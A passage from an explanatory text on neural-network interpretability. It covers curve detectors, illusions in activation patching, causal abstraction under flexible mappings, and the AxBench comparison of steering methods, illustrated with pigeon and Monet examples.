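| Later units that use its output detect things with curves, such as circles | Only roughly, by tracing connections |
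| A circuit with weights set by hand behaves much like the original | Only in a simulation, not in the bird |

These kinds of evidence are strong together because each could go wrong for a different reason. For instance, an unrepresentative collection of photographs could make a unit's strongest examples misleading, but it couldn't affect the tests with synthetic curves. The hand-built circuit tests whether the researchers understood the weights well enough to reproduce what the unit does. Vokey and Tangen's simulated pigeons also behaved much like real ones, but Vokey and Tangen didn't design them by inspecting pigeon brains. Even so, Olah and colleagues didn't understand many of the smaller weights, and they acknowledged that the units might occasionally respond to something other than curves.

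Curves are also an unusually easy case. A computer can draw a curve at any orientation and thickness, but nobody can write a formula for Monet's style and vary one part at a time. A curve is also a visual property, so there is little risk of mistaking a low-level cue for something deeper. A pigeon study could match the tests with synthetic curves quite well and still not show whether a neuron that prefers Monets responds to their style, their skies or the food associated with them.

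### A direction that works by accident

Patching can change a network's answer in the expected way even though the network doesn't normally use the direction. Makelov and colleagues show how with a very small network that copies its input to its output. For an input x, its three hidden units have the activity (x, 0, x). The output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but its activity is always 0. Only the third carries the input through to the output.

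Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes the hidden activity from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. It looks as if the direction carries the input, although it leaves out the third unit, the only one that normally determines the output. The first unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch moved part of that difference into the dormant second unit.

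Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the right next word is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses a signal for which name came first. They searched for a direction that carried this signal, once in the hidden units of one processing block and once in the model's main stream of activity, to which each block adds its output. Their score is the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output that patching removes. A score above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

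| What the researchers patched | Processing block | Main stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activity | −8% | 124% |
| The direction they found | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Patching the whole block slightly helped the model give the right name, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of that name's advantage. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that can't affect the output was removed. In the main stream, the direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal. This comparison is a good test for any patching result, because removing a part that can't affect the output shouldn't change the result. A direction in this block can easily contain such a part, since at least three quarters of the dimensions of the block's hidden activity have no effect on what it passes on.

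Makelov and colleagues think the same mechanism explains why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing weights that apparently don't store it. If so, a successful edit isn't good evidence of where the model stores the fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

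The small network supports the first objection. Its activity can be split into the part along the supposedly false direction, (x/2, x/2, 0), and the rest, (x/2, −x/2, x). The first part contributes x to the output, and the rest contributes −x + x = 0. Described this way, the "false" direction accounts for the whole output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example. They reply that in GPT-2 a similar redescription would have to mix the activity of separate components, and they find it implausible that so many blocks contain pairs of signals that exactly cancel. That seems a good reason to distrust the direction in the block, but it depends on a view about which parts of the network are natural units, and patching alone can't provide that view.

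### Matching a network to any algorithm

Some researchers want to show that a network carries out a whole algorithm, not just that it uses one feature. *Causal Abstraction (2023)* offers a general theory of what this means, partly to guard against "just-so" stories about networks. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if the network's activity can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activity has the same effect as changing the matching variables.

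One algorithm for the sentences about Mary and John has a single variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. The algorithm answers with the other name. To test whether the network works this way, researchers map its activity to a new list of numbers and choose part of the list to stand for the variable. They replace that part with its value from another sentence, then map the whole list back to network activity. The network passes if it gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap.

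The result depends heavily on which mappings the researchers allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any mapping is allowed, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps enough information to tell them all apart, that for each possible answer every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to it, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order.

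If a layer's activity identifies the input, a sufficiently powerful mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activity that leads to that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researchers credit to the network, just as a very flexible probe can learn a task by itself.

The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of mapping and tested them on new examples. With a flexible mapping, they could match the algorithm for names perfectly to language models with random weights. They could also match it to small trained models that had never learned the task. In a different task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of number lists were alike, meaning that the lists were identical in both pairs or in neither. Even an untrained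 network reached more than 80% there.

Simpler mappings were more informative. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the activity, the match for the names task improved roughly as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. With the most flexible mapping, the match was nearly perfect at every stage of training, so it revealed nothing about what the model had learned. The earlier comparisons with random weights illustrate the same point.

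Restricting the mapping is therefore essential, but nobody has a principled way to choose the restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* gives some support to linear mappings, reporting no known case of a large pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Some small networks do store variables this way. The paper also notes that neuroscientists usually map brain activity to models linearly, and that some consider even linear mappings too permissive.

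Recent work on networks gives them some support. *Parasite Features (2026)* reports that a linear mapping with more freedom than a rotation can link features that have no causal connection. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations avoided some of these errors but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible mapping. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* adds that even when a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this doesn't necessarily show where each variable is in the network. A successful match is therefore a weaker result than the work on curve detectors, in which researchers could identify the weights that detect curves.

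### How well do features steer?

If features correspond to things a model can write about, adding one should make the model write about that thing. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* with 500 concepts and two versions of Gemma 2, Google's language model. They gave the models ordinary instructions and tried to make each concept appear in the answers. Another language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these marks, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0.

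They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, using the ranking score in which chance is 0.5. These are the averages:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
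| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not possible |

The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activity, detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods. Wu and colleagues say it exploits statistical quirks of the texts, which a language model wrote. High detection scores on these texts are therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything beyond the words.

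A direction that works well for reading a property from a network's activity can work badly for changing that property. Suppose one unit carries a Monet signal plus random noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But showing the network a Monet raises only the first unit, while steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second.

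Prompting is a hard standard to meet, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison was also unfair to sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features of the larger Gemma model using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags, kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site, and chose a separate steering strength for each.

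With these labels, steering came close to the earlier LoRA results and matched them for several sites, but it remained behind prompting. Part of the improvement may come from easier topics, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But easier topics alone don't explain why steering mostly closed the gap with prompting in how well it included the topic. The pipeline also favoured features with a strong effect on the output, but leaving out that step made only a modest difference.

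So some features do steer well when they have a suitable label. The result is weaker evidence about a typical feature, because the researchers kept only the best matches. Also in 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that restricted autoencoders changed single facts about as well as fully trained ones, so an autoencoder can change an output even if training hasn't found the network's own features.

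In Wu and colleagues' tests, stronger steering also always made the models worse at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage, which makes it more like a lesion than it first appears.

### Steering with a low-level cue

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm that a feature's label is correct, rather than a quirk of the texts used to find it. Steering does rule out some mistakes. For example, a feature that responds to full stops might be mislabelled "baseball" because full stops happen to be common in posts about baseball, but steering with it is unlikely to make a model write about baseball.

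But steering doesn't show whether a feature represents baseball or merely makes the word "baseball" more likely. Once the model has written the word, it will probably go on to mention pitchers and bats, because those words tend to follow it in ordinary text. A judge who checks whether the answer includes baseball would give both kinds of feature the top score.

Suppose a network has learned to name Monets by their bright skies. Adding activity along its bright-sky direction will make it answer "Monet" more often, even for a Picasso. This shows that the direction affects the answer, which correlation could not show. It doesn't show that the direction represents Monet's style, still less that the network has a concept of that style, because a low-level cue should also steer the network if the network relies on it.

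A better test changes both the network's activity and the picture. Researchers could set the activity along the supposed Monet direction to its usual value for other painters and see which paintings the network then misclassifies.

| Painting | If the direction follows Monet's style | If it follows bright skies |
|---|---|---|
| Monet with a bright sky | More errors | More errors |
| Monet with a dark sky | More errors | Little change |
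| Renoir with a bright sky | Little change | Fewer mistaken answers of "Monet" |

Most Monets in an ordinary collection might belong in the first row, where the two explanations agree. The Monets with dark skies and the Renoirs distinguish the explanations. An experimenter can show a pigeon the same three kinds of painting and can easily change the sky in a picture, but can't remove the bird's signal for a bright sky without affecting the rest of its vision.
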